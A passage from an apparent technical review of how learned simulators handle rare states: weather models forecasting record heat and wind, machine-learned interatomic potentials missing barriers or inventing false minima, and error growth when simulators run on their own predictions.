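When the outcome is 4, the ideal forecast averages 2, because an outcome that high is usually due partly to unpredictable noise. When the outcome is 6, the forecast averages 3, so the shortfall grows from 2 to 3. The shortfall increases linearly with the outcome, as it did in the benchmark, even though this forecast has no cap. If we sort the same cases by forecast instead, the bias disappears, and the outcomes average 2 when the forecast is 2.

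Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove a more general version that does not assume a normal distribution. If the forecast information stays fixed, raising the threshold for what counts as extreme never reduces the ideal forecast's shortfall. The growing bias therefore does not by itself show that the learned models cannot extrapolate.

It also does not explain why HRES did better. A single physics-based run can be modeled as S + N′, where N′ is noise of the same size as the real noise but independent of it. When the outcome is 4, this run also averages 2, but its own noise raises its root-mean-square error to about 2.35, against 2.12 for the ideal mean forecast. If HRES has a smaller bias on records, the reason may be that it predicts a larger share of the outcome, that its forecasts are too extreme in general, or that the data used to check it favor it.

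Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison is unfair in principle, because a model trained on squared error estimates the average outcome, while HRES shows one possible outcome. They report that on heat records HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases, which they attribute to a single run not being pulled toward the average. In the simple example above, though, a single run would be warmer than the average only half the time. The higher figure suggests that HRES had some information the ensemble lacked, or that the ensemble's forecasts were too cool.

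Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes also rewards predicting extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts a catastrophe every day will look excellent if judged only on the days with catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on the cases in which both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had the smaller errors.

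This check is better evidence than the main comparison, because an ideal mean forecast should have the smallest squared error in any group of cases selected using the forecasts themselves. The operational GraphCast had also been trained further on ECMWF's analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. But the check covers only one learned model and far fewer cases. It also measures both forecasts against the analysis that HRES starts from, which may favour HRES.

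### Scoring the whole range of outcomes

A probabilistic model avoids part of this trouble, because it can give a record a 20% chance while its average forecast stays below the record. Scoring it requires a measure that counts both missed records and false alarms. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is no higher than z, and let x be the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability score is

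CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

where 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The threshold-weighted version uses the same formula but starts the integral at a threshold u, here the old record. How a forecast spreads its probability below the record then makes no difference, but every day still counts, including the days when no record falls.

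Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the threshold-weighted score with an old record of 40 °C and a forecast centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the forecast scores 1.45. If it reaches only 38 °C, the forecast still scores 0.60 because it placed some probability above the record. A warmer forecast, centred on 43 °C with the same spread, scores 0.23 on the 43 °C day and 2.44 on the 38 °C day. The warmer forecast would look better on the 43 °C day alone, but over both days it does worse, with a total of about 2.7 against 2.0.

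A second measure, the Brier score, evaluates only the forecast probability that the record will be broken. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used these scores to compare four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They took the earlier records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021 and also checked the forecasts against ERA5. Two days ahead, all four learned ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores on temperature, by 18 to 34% for heat records and 34 to 41% for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold.

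For wind, three of the four models beat the physics-based ensemble by 16 to 19% at two days ahead. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse than the ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues also raised the threshold above the old record, in steps scaled to how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. With the threshold two steps above the record, two of the three leading models were nearly 5% worse than the ensemble for wind at ten days ahead. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout.

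The heat advantage, by contrast, grew as they raised the threshold. With the threshold two steps higher, it was between 55 and 62% for forecasts two days ahead. That figure is uncertain because only 28 heat cases were that extreme, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heat wave. Part of the growth came from a fault in the physics-based ensemble, which gave such extremes more than eight times the probability their actual frequency justified.

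Much of the improvement for heat came from days when no record fell. For WeatherNext 2, a learned ensemble from Google, about 99% of the two-day improvement at the old record came from giving less probability to records that did not occur. For a city planning for heat, the benefit was therefore mainly fewer false alarms. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the complete forecast distribution only on the cases where a heat record fell, WeatherNext 2 was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble. That comparison suffers from the forecaster's dilemma, because scoring only the extremes that occurred can reward forecasts that predict extremes too often. For the deepest cold records, all four learned ensembles did better on the records that happened, and WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the loss on them.

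Wessel and colleagues studied heat records in the same year with a finer grid and two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned ensembles. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but its Brier score was still worse than the learned ensembles'. So a large part of the physics-based ensemble's misses came from a temperature bias and too narrow a spread, which forecasters can correct without a learned weather model.

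They define records using data up to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so some of their records may have been no hotter than temperatures in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by defining records relative to data from 1979 to 2021.

Running a deterministic model many times from slightly altered starting states also produces a range of forecasts. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of altering the starting states for three learned models. All four narrowed the gap to the physics-based ensemble and to a learned model trained to give probabilities, but none closed it. The choice of model mattered more than the method of alteration.

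### Which data count as the truth

No data set gives the exact temperature of every grid cell. ERA5 combines observations with a single version of ECMWF's physics-based model throughout its whole period. The operational analysis, from which HRES starts, uses a newer version at a finer resolution. On the grid used by Wessel and colleagues, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the operational analysis contained 795,818. Only 317,268 records appeared in both.

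Zhang and colleagues checked HRES against the operational analysis and the ERA5-trained models against ERA5, as is usual. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, but checked every model against both datasets. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of forecasts two days ahead for records that they selected using ERA5.

| Model | Heat, checked against ERA5 (K) | Heat, checked against the operational analysis (K) | Wind, checked against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, checked against the operational analysis (m/s) |
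|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat records, HRES is the worst of the four when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against the operational analysis, even though the cases and forecasts are the same. The same reversal occurs for cold records and in ordinary weather, so much of the temperature disagreement has nothing to do with extremes. The reversal also remains when cases are selected by forecast. When GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, GraphCast has the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 kelvin versus 1.31), and HRES has the smaller error against the operational analysis (0.90 versus 1.09).

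HRES has the smallest error on observed wind records, regardless of which data set is used to select the records or to measure the error. The learned models have a real weakness here, though smoothing might explain it. FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, as expected if its forecasts move toward the average as uncertainty grows. GraphCast's count also fell, while the counts for HRES and Pangu-Weather rose slightly. When a learned model and HRES both forecast a wind record, the learned model had the smaller error against ERA5.

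The learned ensembles' results also depend on which dataset they are checked against. Against the operational analysis, three of the four in the 2022 comparison generally lost their advantage on heat at the old record and regained it only at higher thresholds. WeatherNext 2, which was further trained on that analysis and starts its forecasts from it, kept its advantage. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the records come from ERA5, so the physics-based ensemble may score worse because its model climate is slightly different.

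Weather station observations are a more independent check, although both data sets already include them. Wessel and colleagues found that the two learned ensembles still did better than the physics-based one on heat records at 5,778 stations, with Brier scores 7 to 10% better three days ahead and 16 to 19% better twelve hours later. But half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

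### New in one place or new everywhere

Zhang and colleagues' finding that deterministic learned models underestimate the strength of observed record-breaking winds holds up, and forecasters who use a single learned forecast to warn of storms should take it seriously. Zhang and colleagues' strongest conclusion, that there is a structural limit on what learned models can forecast, goes beyond their evidence. They also suggested that probabilistic models would probably face similar difficulties because they train on the same history. But for heat in 2022, probabilistic models have not shown a disadvantage against the physics-based ensemble when forecasts are checked against station measurements.

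The reply is limited because both studies of the learned ensembles rest mainly on a single year and are preprints. Messori and colleagues considered only peer-reviewed work, and only a handful of the 73 papers deal explicitly with records. They conclude that physics-based models still have the advantage on records, but almost all of those evaluations used deterministic learned models. Beating the physics-based ensemble is also weak evidence of absolute skill at thresholds where that ensemble is badly wrong.

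Neither side tested states unlike anything in the training data for any place or time of year, which matters more for learned simulators in general. A heat record for one grid cell and month may resemble conditions the model has seen many times in a hotter month or a warmer region. The Dubai forecast seems to have succeeded because of this kind of resemblance. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. Wessel and colleagues likewise say that their results do not rule out a failure to extrapolate.

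The cyclone experiment comes closest to such a test, and the objections to the record benchmark mostly don't apply to it. Selecting strong storms would make any mean forecast look too weak, but this would also affect the version trained on the full data, which still forecast those storms far better. The experiment's weakness is that it used FourCastNet, an old deterministic model. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. They also suggest testing on simulated extremes that never occurred. This would give many more cases than one year of weather, especially with methods that steer a physics-based simulation toward rare events, as in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025). Until someone retrains a probabilistic model without the strongest storms, we cannot tell from its good scores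 on local records whether it would forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

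## States seldom visited in training: barriers and close contacts between atoms

Chemists have an advantage over forecasters when they study rare states. They can run a quantum-mechanical calculation on any arrangement of atoms, including one that almost never occurs, and compare the result with the learned prediction. Their learned simulators, trained on such calculations (usually DFT), go by the name of machine-learned interatomic potentials, and UMA is one of them. A potential usually gets the energy of a group of atoms by adding up one contribution per atom:

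E = Σᵢ Eᵢ,  Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

Here Eᵢ is a learned function of atom i and its neighbours within a few ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), rᵢ is the atom's position and Fᵢ is the force on it.

The energy is like a landscape in which each point is an arrangement of the atoms and the height is that arrangement's energy. Stable arrangements lie at the bottoms of valleys, or minima. A metastable state is a shallower valley that the atoms eventually leave. To reach another valley, the atoms cross a pass, called the transition state. The barrier is the height of this pass above the starting valley.

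### How seldom a simulation reaches a barrier

The obvious source of training arrangements is molecular dynamics, the step-by-step simulation of atomic motion, with DFT supplying the forces. At temperature T, such a simulation visits an arrangement with energy E above the minimum less often than the minimum itself, by the factor

w = exp(−E / k_BT)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, k_BT is about 0.0259 electronvolts (eV). A state 0.5 eV above the minimum therefore has a relative weight of exp(−19.3), or about 4 in a billion.

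The rate of crossing a barrier of height B follows the same exponential, k = A exp(−B / k_BT), where A is roughly the number of attempts per second. Atoms in a molecule or solid vibrate about 10¹³ times a second, so they would cross a barrier of 0.5 eV about 40,000 times a second, or once every 25 microseconds. A DFT simulation of a solid might last 60 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so one crossing would occur in about every 400,000 simulations on average.

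A reaction's rate is very sensitive to the height of its barrier. If a potential makes the barrier 0.1 eV too low, the predicted reaction at 300 K, where kT is about 0.0259 eV, is exp(0.1/0.0259), or about 48, times too fast. Yet the training data may contain no states near the top of the barrier, the region that matters most for the rate.

Running the simulation at a higher temperature raises the weights of high-energy states. At 1,000 K, the state at 0.5 eV has a weight of about 3 in a thousand. But a molecule can distort in many ways, and most high-energy distortions are far from the top of a barrier.

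### Training on the paths of reactions

In 2022, the common training sets for small molecules consisted almost entirely of arrangements at or near energy minima. Schreiner, Bhowmik and colleagues (2022) instead collected DFT calculations along reaction paths in *Transition1x*. They laid a chain of ten arrangements between the starting molecule and the product, then moved each one toward lower energy, at right angles to the chain, until the chain crossed the energy barrier at its lowest point. The method worked for 10,073 of 11,961 reactions and produced 9.6 million calculations.

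They then trained the same network design on three datasets. The test molecules had chemical formulas that did not occur in training. The table gives root-mean-square errors in energy.

| Training data | Error on held-out data of the same kind (eV) | Error on transition states (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| QM9x (minima) | 0.04 | 3.13 |
| ANI1x (distorted molecules) | 0.044 | 0.629 |
| Transition1x (reaction paths) | 0.102 | 0.112 |

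The network trained on ANI1x was 14 times less accurate on transition states than on ANI1x test data, even though the dataset's developers had deliberately distorted the molecules and kept the arrangements on which several models disagreed. Forces also vary more widely in ANI1x than in Transition1x, but a transition state has no net force on any atom, so large forces don't indicate that one is near. The distances between heavier atoms varied less in ANI1x. Random distortion would produce the more extreme distances only if many atoms moved the right way at once.

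On ANI1x's test data, the network trained on Transition1x's reaction paths had an error of 0.365 eV, eight times that of the network trained on ANI1x. An error of 0.112 eV is still large for a barrier, enough to change the rate at 300 K about 76-fold, although part of it may cancel when the starting molecule's energy is subtracted.

### Missing and invented valleys

A potential can also be inaccurate for states beyond a barrier. In *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2024), Kang, Purcell and colleagues examined 112 solids that already had DFT simulations of up to 60 picoseconds. They first trained potentials in the usual way, on snapshots drawn at random from those simulations. For every material, the average errors on unseen snapshots were below 0.001 electronvolts (eV) per atom in energy and 0.01 eV per ångström in force.

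Ten of the potentials nevertheless had serious faults outside the training data that could not be detected from their test errors. The potential for copper iodide lacked a metastable state that DFT confirms. The other nine had metastable states that do not exist in DFT.

Both faults have the same cause. Snapshots are plentiful at the bottom of the valley but scarce up its sides, and beyond the last of them the data no longer constrain the fitted surface. There, the fit can miss a second valley by continuing to rise where the true surface dips, or create a false one by bending downward where the true surface keeps rising. Test snapshots seldom reach that far, which is also why held-out errors did not reveal the false low-energy shapes of ethanol and aspirin.

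In copper iodide, a defect that can form spontaneously at 300 K lowers the thermal conductivity by a factor of 3.5. In one DFT simulation, the defect appeared only after more than 35 picoseconds. To imitate a researcher who knows nothing about the defect, Kang and colleagues trained their first potential on a run in which it never appeared. They then ran 30 one-nanosecond simulations with that potential, and no defect formed. In silver gallium selenide, the first potential produced a defect after 480 picoseconds, but in a structure that has a very unfavourable energy according to DFT. Adding more snapshots from the original DFT run did not fix this, because they all came from the same energy basin.

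To fix this, they used active learning, in which a program chooses new arrangements of atoms to label with DFT. They trained six potentials on different subsets of the data and from different random starting values, then ran a simulation using the average of the six forces. The program favoured snapshots for which the six potentials' predictions differed unusually widely, and tended to skip those with very high energies. After labelling 30 such snapshots with DFT, they retrained the potentials and started another round. For copper iodide, the missing valley appeared by the fifth round, although they had not specified it in advance.

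For silver gallium selenide, DFT could correct the false valley only in rounds when a simulation happened to enter it. Kang and colleagues tried three measures of disagreement. With two of them, no simulation entered the false valley, so it probably remained, and the test error fell steadily, as in ordinary training. With the third, based on the largest disagreement about a force, simulations entered the valley and DFT corrected it. The test error then jumped, because the network had to fit a few distant points as well as the many near the minimum. A developer choosing among the three potentials by test error would therefore have rejected the corrected one, even though its error stayed below 0.5 meV per atom and 30 further simulations of a nanosecond each produced no false defect.

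Some other standard checks would also have missed the faults. For example, researchers often validate a potential by comparing the frequencies of the crystal's vibrations, which carry heat, with DFT values. The potentials passed this test before active learning because it only involves small displacements from the minimum. The faults did show up in the lifetimes of the vibrations in a full simulation, which were too long for copper iodide and too short for silver gallium selenide, even in runs where no defect formed, because the atoms kept starting toward the second valley and turning back.

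The count of ten out of 112 is probably too low, because a valley that neither the DFT run nor the exploring simulations reached would have gone unnoticed. The evidence for the remedy is also incomplete. Kang and colleagues report that defects in copper iodide now form with the right probability, but the DFT simulation was too short to establish that probability. They therefore treated a learned potential as the truth, repeated the procedure against it, and compared 50 long simulations from each. This shows that the procedure can recover a known frequency, but not that the frequency for copper iodide is right.

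### Mapping every valley and pass of a molecule

For a small molecule, researchers can search for all the energy minima and the transition states between them instead of waiting for a simulation to find them. Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025), in *Global properties of the energy landscape*, did this with DFT for six molecules, including ethanol and aspirin. The search took more than 100,000 processor hours and found 28 minima and 67 transition states. They then ran the same kind of search on seven learned potentials. Three were designs they trained separately for each molecule, and four were pre-trained general-purpose potentials.

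Every potential missed more than half of the transition states and had false minima, in which a bond had formed or broken or a hydrogen atom had more than one bond. The search should not have found such structures, because it only rotated parts of the molecule around existing bonds. GFN2-xTB, an older, approximate quantum-mechanical method with fitted constants, produced no false minima.

The usual training data for these molecules come from simulations at 500 K. For salicylic acid, those simulations reached higher energies than the paths between energy minima did, but their atomic arrangements all fell into one cluster. The paths covered a much more varied set. Potentials trained only on the simulation data had low errors on similar data, but their errors were about a hundred times larger at the minima and transition states.

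Adding up to 500 arrangements from the paths improved the energies, the forces and the number of correct minima. For one route between two forms of salicylic acid, it brought the predicted average crossing time at low temperature closer to the DFT value by a factor of 10,000 for one potential and a million for another. But the potentials trained on the extra data also had more false structures. Cărare and colleagues suggest that the extra data made the surfaces rougher. A plausible reason is that a few hundred points along narrow paths add no data to most of the surrounding landscape.

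Some of the extra minima may come from differences in search effort. The study ran 20 searches per molecule from different starting points with each learned potential, but one long search and a manual check with DFT. This could explain extra minima that look sensible, but not those in which a hydrogen atom has two bonds.

### Atoms that come too close

Atomic nuclei repel each other strongly at short distances, so atoms almost never get very close in an ordinary simulation, and the training data contain few examples of this repulsion. *Improving robustness and training efficiency of machine-learned potentials* (Yan, Fan and Zhu, 2025) examines the consequences in LLZO, a ceramic through which lithium ions move easily and a candidate material for solid-state batteries.

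Yan and colleagues trained a potential through 13 rounds of active learning, which gave 802 training structures. In simulations above about 900 K, some lithium ions clumped together at separations of 0.13 and 0.65 ångströms. To find out why, they used the potential to calculate the energy of two lithium atoms alone in a box. As the atoms approached each other, the energy rose, as it should, until they were 1.32 ångströms apart. At shorter distances it fell into two false minima, at about 0.7 and 0.15 ångströms, close to the separations seen in the clumps.

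The top of the false barrier was at 2.05 eV. At 1,200 K, the hottest temperature simulated, that has the same Boltzmann weight as 0.51 eV at 300 K, a few in a billion. But the simulation contained 3,584 lithium ions and ran for up to two nanoseconds, so the ions had many chances to cross the barrier. The comparison is rough because the surrounding crystal changes the barrier. The clumps made the cooling crystal change structure at about 740 K instead of about 880 K, but they hardly affected how fast the lithium moved, the property battery researchers mostly care about and would probably check.

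Active learning improved the repulsion very slowly. Over the 13 rounds, the false barrier rose from 1.31 to 2.05 eV and the distance at which repulsion failed shrank from 1.51 to 1.32 ångströms. Yan and colleagues then supplied the repulsion themselves, with a standard formula from the study of atomic collisions:

U(r) = (1/4πε₀) (Z₁Z₂e²/r) φ(r/a) f(r)

The first part is the electrical repulsion between two nuclei with atomic numbers Z₁ and Z₂ at distance r. The function φ, with length scale a, reduces this repulsion to account for the electrons around the nuclei. The switch f equals 1 below 0.9 ångströms and falls to 0 at 1.8 ångströms, beyond which only the learned potential is used.

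With this term and the same 802 structures, the clumps disappeared and the change of crystal structure happened at the right temperature again. A version trained on only 25 structures did nearly as well. A faster training schedule went up to 1,200 K in three rounds. Without the term, 58% of the structures in the last round contained clumps, compared with none when the term was included.

The reference model in this study was also a learned potential, trained on 2,024 DFT structures, and its repulsion failed below 1.15 ångströms. Close agreement with it is therefore not direct evidence of agreement with DFT. The absence of clumps is more convincing, because the repulsion formula prevents them regardless of the training data. The fix works because repulsion at close range is simple and well understood. A reaction barrier depends on how electrons rearrange as bonds break, and no comparably short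 formula is known for that.

### Softened surfaces in general-purpose potentials

General-purpose potentials cover most of the periodic table, and people often use them without further training. The early ones were trained mainly on the Materials Project, a database whose structures come largely from DFT runs that relax a crystal to its energy minimum. Deng, Choi and colleagues tested three of these potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 (*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, 2024). They found that all three made the energy landscape too flat, a fault they call softening. The predicted energy rose too slowly away from the minima, and the barriers between minima were too low.

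For 470 paths along which a magnesium ion can move through a solid, the average barrier errors were 0.49 eV for M3GNet, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, and most of the predicted barriers were too low. At 300 K, even a 0.30 eV error changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 100,000. To test how general this error was, Deng and colleagues sampled ten high-energy atomic arrangements of each of 1,000 compounds and plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces. A slope below 1 indicates softening, meaning that the predicted forces are generally too small. More than 90% of the compounds had a slope below 1 with all three potentials.

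An error that is always in the same direction is easy to reduce. Deng and colleagues multiplied the predicted energy by a constant c, which also multiplies every force by c, and fitted c to a single high-energy arrangement of a lithium borophosphate. For CHGNet, the slope rose from 0.86 to 0.97. The average force error fell by only 13%, from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström, so most of the error was not uniform softening. Retraining the whole network on ten arrangements reduced the error to 0.125 eV per ångström.

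Such a constant also cannot repair the faults that Kang and colleagues found. Scaling up a landscape makes it steeper but does not move its minima or passes, so this cannot add a missing minimum and makes any false minimum deeper.

Later potentials show much less softening, partly because their training data is broader. *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* (2025) introduced MatPES, a set of 504,811 structures that deliberately includes many away from minima. According to *FP-DeErr* (2026), about 27% of its atoms are far from equilibrium. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026), the largest potentials predicted forces on high-energy structures that averaged 98% of the DFT value, compared with 86% for a small one. Model size made more difference than the choice of dataset among the models compared there, which suggests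 that the early softening came partly from limited capacity, not only from a shortage of high-energy examples. Large errors in opposite directions could still cancel to give an average of 98%. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* still lists softening at surfaces, defects and transition states among the faults that call for extra training data.

The most encouraging results on barriers come from molecules. In *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Marks, Vandezande and Gomes (2026) used each of five learned potentials and GFN2-xTB to predict transition states from the start and end points of 58 reactions, then refined the predictions with DFT. With MACE-OMol25, trained on about 100 million DFT calculations, the refinement reached the correct transition state for 56 of the 58 reactions (96.6%). For organic reactions,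 it needed fewer than four DFT force calculations each, around 95% fewer than a search that uses DFT throughout. The training set, OMol25, includes structures along reaction paths, so the result is consistent with what Schreiner and colleagues found with far less data.

The result of Marks and colleagues does not overturn that of Cărare and colleagues, who tested none of the potentials trained on OMol25 and set a harder task. Their searches had to find the passes without being given the valleys to connect. Marks and colleagues also counted a search as successful if DFT could finish it, so a potential could succeed with the wrong barrier height as long as it put the pass in roughly the right place. That is enough for a chemist who takes the final energy from DFT. A long simulation that uses only the learned potential also depends on the height, and an error of 0.1 eV still makes a reaction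 48 times too fast or too slow.

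## How a simulator run on its own predictions leaves its training data

In a test on held-out data, the simulator makes every prediction from a true state. In a simulation of moving atoms, it starts from one true state and then uses each prediction as the next input, which is called a rollout. The simulator can then reach states that the real system would never enter, as in Yin and Li's flat-line example.

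If a learned potential makes the force pulling an atom back to its place in a crystal slightly too weak, the atom moves a little further out than it should. The next input is then a crystal with one atom out of place. Such arrangements are scarcer in the training data, so the next force is likely to be less accurate. If it is again too weak, the atom may move to a position for which there are no training examples. If it is too strong, the atom swings back and the run may recover. A nanosecond of simulated time takes about a million steps, so the atom has many chances to reach a position outside the training data. This mismatch between training on true states and running on predictions is an old problem, and *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?* (2026) cites papers on it from 2015.

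### How the errors add up

Let P be one step of the reference system and f one step of the simulator. After n steps the true state is uₙ, the simulator's state is ûₙ, and the error is eₙ = ûₙ − uₙ. Then

eₙ₊₁ = f(ûₙ) − P(uₙ) = [P(ûₙ) − P(uₙ)] + [f(ûₙ) − P(ûₙ)]

The first bracket is the old error, carried forward as the reference system would carry it. The second is the new mistake that the simulator makes from its own current state. If one step of the reference system multiplies the difference between two states by at most L, and the new mistake is never larger than ε, then

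|eₙ₊₁| ≤ L|eₙ| + ε

and, for a run that starts from a true state,

|eₙ| ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

Over 100 steps, the bound is about 2,610ε for L = 1.05 and about 20ε for L = 0.95. For L = 0.95, it stays below 20ε however long the run lasts.

L is above 1 in chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, where small differences grow, and no training can remove that growth. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* argues that learned simulators of any sufficiently hard problem eventually diverge, with exceptions such as systems that settle into a steady state. Errors can also stay small for a while in some other systems. *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) reports a 50-step run for equations that describe the firing of nerve cells. The errors in the two variables were about 0.5% and 0.7% at the end, and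 one of them shrank at first because the system itself relaxes. However, the run covered only half a unit of the model's time.

The bound can be much larger than the actual error. Mistakes in different directions partly cancel, and a weather forecast's error stops growing once the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a random day from the same season.

It can also be far too optimistic if ε comes from a held-out test, which measures mistakes only at true states. In the bound, ε has to cover every state the simulator reaches, and the mistakes usually grow away from the data. Suppose the mistake is ε₀ on the true path and rises by a tenth of the distance from it. With L = 0.95, the recurrence becomes

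|eₙ₊₁| ≤ 0.95|eₙ| + (ε₀ + 0.1|eₙ|) = 1.05|eₙ| + ε₀

The bound after 100 steps rises from 20ε₀ to 2,610ε₀, although the reference system still damps errors and the held-out score is unchanged.

### Why one-step error can pick the wrong simulator

A diverging run looks the same whether the cause is chaos in the real system or a fault in the simulator. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, distinguish the two with an amplification ratio. They recorded the errors that a learned simulator makes when started from true states, then calculated how those errors would have grown under the true equations. The ratio is the simulator's actual error divided by this calculated error. A ratio near 1 means that the simulator amplifies errors about as much as the real system would.

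In one study, researchers trained small networks on four chaotic equations in one dimension and measured their errors after one Lyapunov time, the time in which a small difference grows on average by a factor of about 2.7. For one of the equations, this takes 123 steps. After those steps, a plain convolutional network had an error of 0.84, but its mistakes would have grown only to 0.13 under the true equations. A residual network, which has shortcuts between its layers, had an error of about 0.07, the same as its mistakes would have reached under the true equations. The plain network's error was therefore twelve times the residual network's, although it would have been only about twice as large if both networks' mistakes had grown under the true equations.

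One simulator of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test of chaos, had a one-step error of only 0.4%, but within four steps its error exceeded half the normal variation of the data. At the equation's average rate of error growth, four steps enlarge an error by about 7%, so chaos can explain very little of this increase.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent this because training on single steps controls only the one-step error. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) explains that the one-step error sets how fast error enters a run, while the simulator's response to small changes in its input sets how fast that error grows. Two simulators with the same one-step error can therefore diverge from the true trajectory at very different rates, and a simulator with a lower one-step error can be less accurate over a long run. Singh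 (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found such a reversal between training methods for a simulator of a walking robot.

Climate simulators have the longest rollouts. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (*ACE2*, 2024) trained a model of the atmosphere to predict two six-hour steps, but simulating a century takes about 146,000. No run can match the actual weather for that long, so they judged runs by their average climate. They trained four copies of the model on each of two datasets, and the loss on held-out data fell steadily for all eight. The error in the average climate of five-year runs fell for about the first 50,000 training updates, but after that it could rise with more training.

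They therefore choose which saved copy of the network to use by running each one for five years from eight starting dates. For a later version, *ACE2-SOM* (2024) reports that long-run skill usually peaked before the 15th pass through the data, while the training loss might not have settled by the 30th. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) still describes using eight five-year runs to choose the final network.

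### Molecular simulations that break down

Chemists seldom need the exact path of each atom, so the gradual growth of small errors matters less to them than a run that ends in an impossible structure. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*, Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026) compared five designs of machine-learned potential on a cluster of 149 atoms, mostly cadmium and selenium. They trained each on 1,000 snapshots from a DFT simulation and tested its forces on the other 2,000. They then ran simulations with the potentials at 300 K for a nanosecond (a million steps). A run counted as stable if it finished without a numerical failure and stayed within preset limits on the structure and the forces. The table gives the force errors for networks of the size used in the runs, in thousandths of an electronvolt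 per ångström.

| Design | Held-out force error | Outcome of the run | DFT structures added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | Unstable | 95, still unstable |
| MACE | 24 | Unstable | 34, then stable |
| NequIP | 28 | Stable | None needed |
| PaiNN | 34 | Unstable | 100, still unstable |
| SchNet | 89 | Failed within 40 picoseconds | Still failed |

The design with the smallest force error was unstable, and the only one that was stable from the start had more than twice that error. All 3,000 snapshots came from a single 7.5-picosecond simulation, so the held-out ones closely resembled the training ones. The test run was more than 130 times as long. The evidence against Allegro is largely that the forces predicted by ten trained copies repeatedly differed by more than a set limit, which is less direct evidence than a molecule falling apart. The test also covered only one cluster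 at one temperature, which is too little to rank the designs in general.

In *Beyond Force Metrics*, Maheshwari, Ock and colleagues (2025) measured how long simulations ran before breaking down. They simulated aspirin at 500 K for up to 300 picoseconds with two versions of one design, GemNet-T, and counted a run as broken down when any bond length was wrong by more than half an ångström. The two versions' force errors differed by only about 0.4 millielectronvolts per ångström, but the version trained on aspirin alone lasted 43 picoseconds on average, while the version first trained on two million catalyst structures lasted 274. These averages come from three runs each, and the abstract reports a smaller gain of up to three times. The longer-lasting network was also larger, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference. Further training of the aspirin-only network sometimes lowered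 its force error but made its simulations break down sooner.

### Remedies and their costs

Multi-step training lets the simulator run on its own predictions during training and penalises the error at each step of the run. With K steps from a recorded state u₀, the loss is

(1/K) Σₖ |fᵏ(u₀) − uₖ|²

where fᵏ means k applications of the simulator. The network now meets its own slightly wrong states, and the loss rewards it for returning toward the recorded path. AIFS has a training stage of this kind.

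Singh measured the effect by starting two nearly identical runs inside each robot simulator and tracking the gap between them. For simulators trained on single steps, the gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second. It shrank at 0.43 per second with eight-step training and at 1.38 per second with 32-step training. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, these rates multiply a small error by about 3.4, 0.42 and 0.06 respectively. The simulators trained on 32 steps had the smallest error after 100 steps but the largest error after one step. The test covered one robot with one gait, and the recordings came from a simulation.

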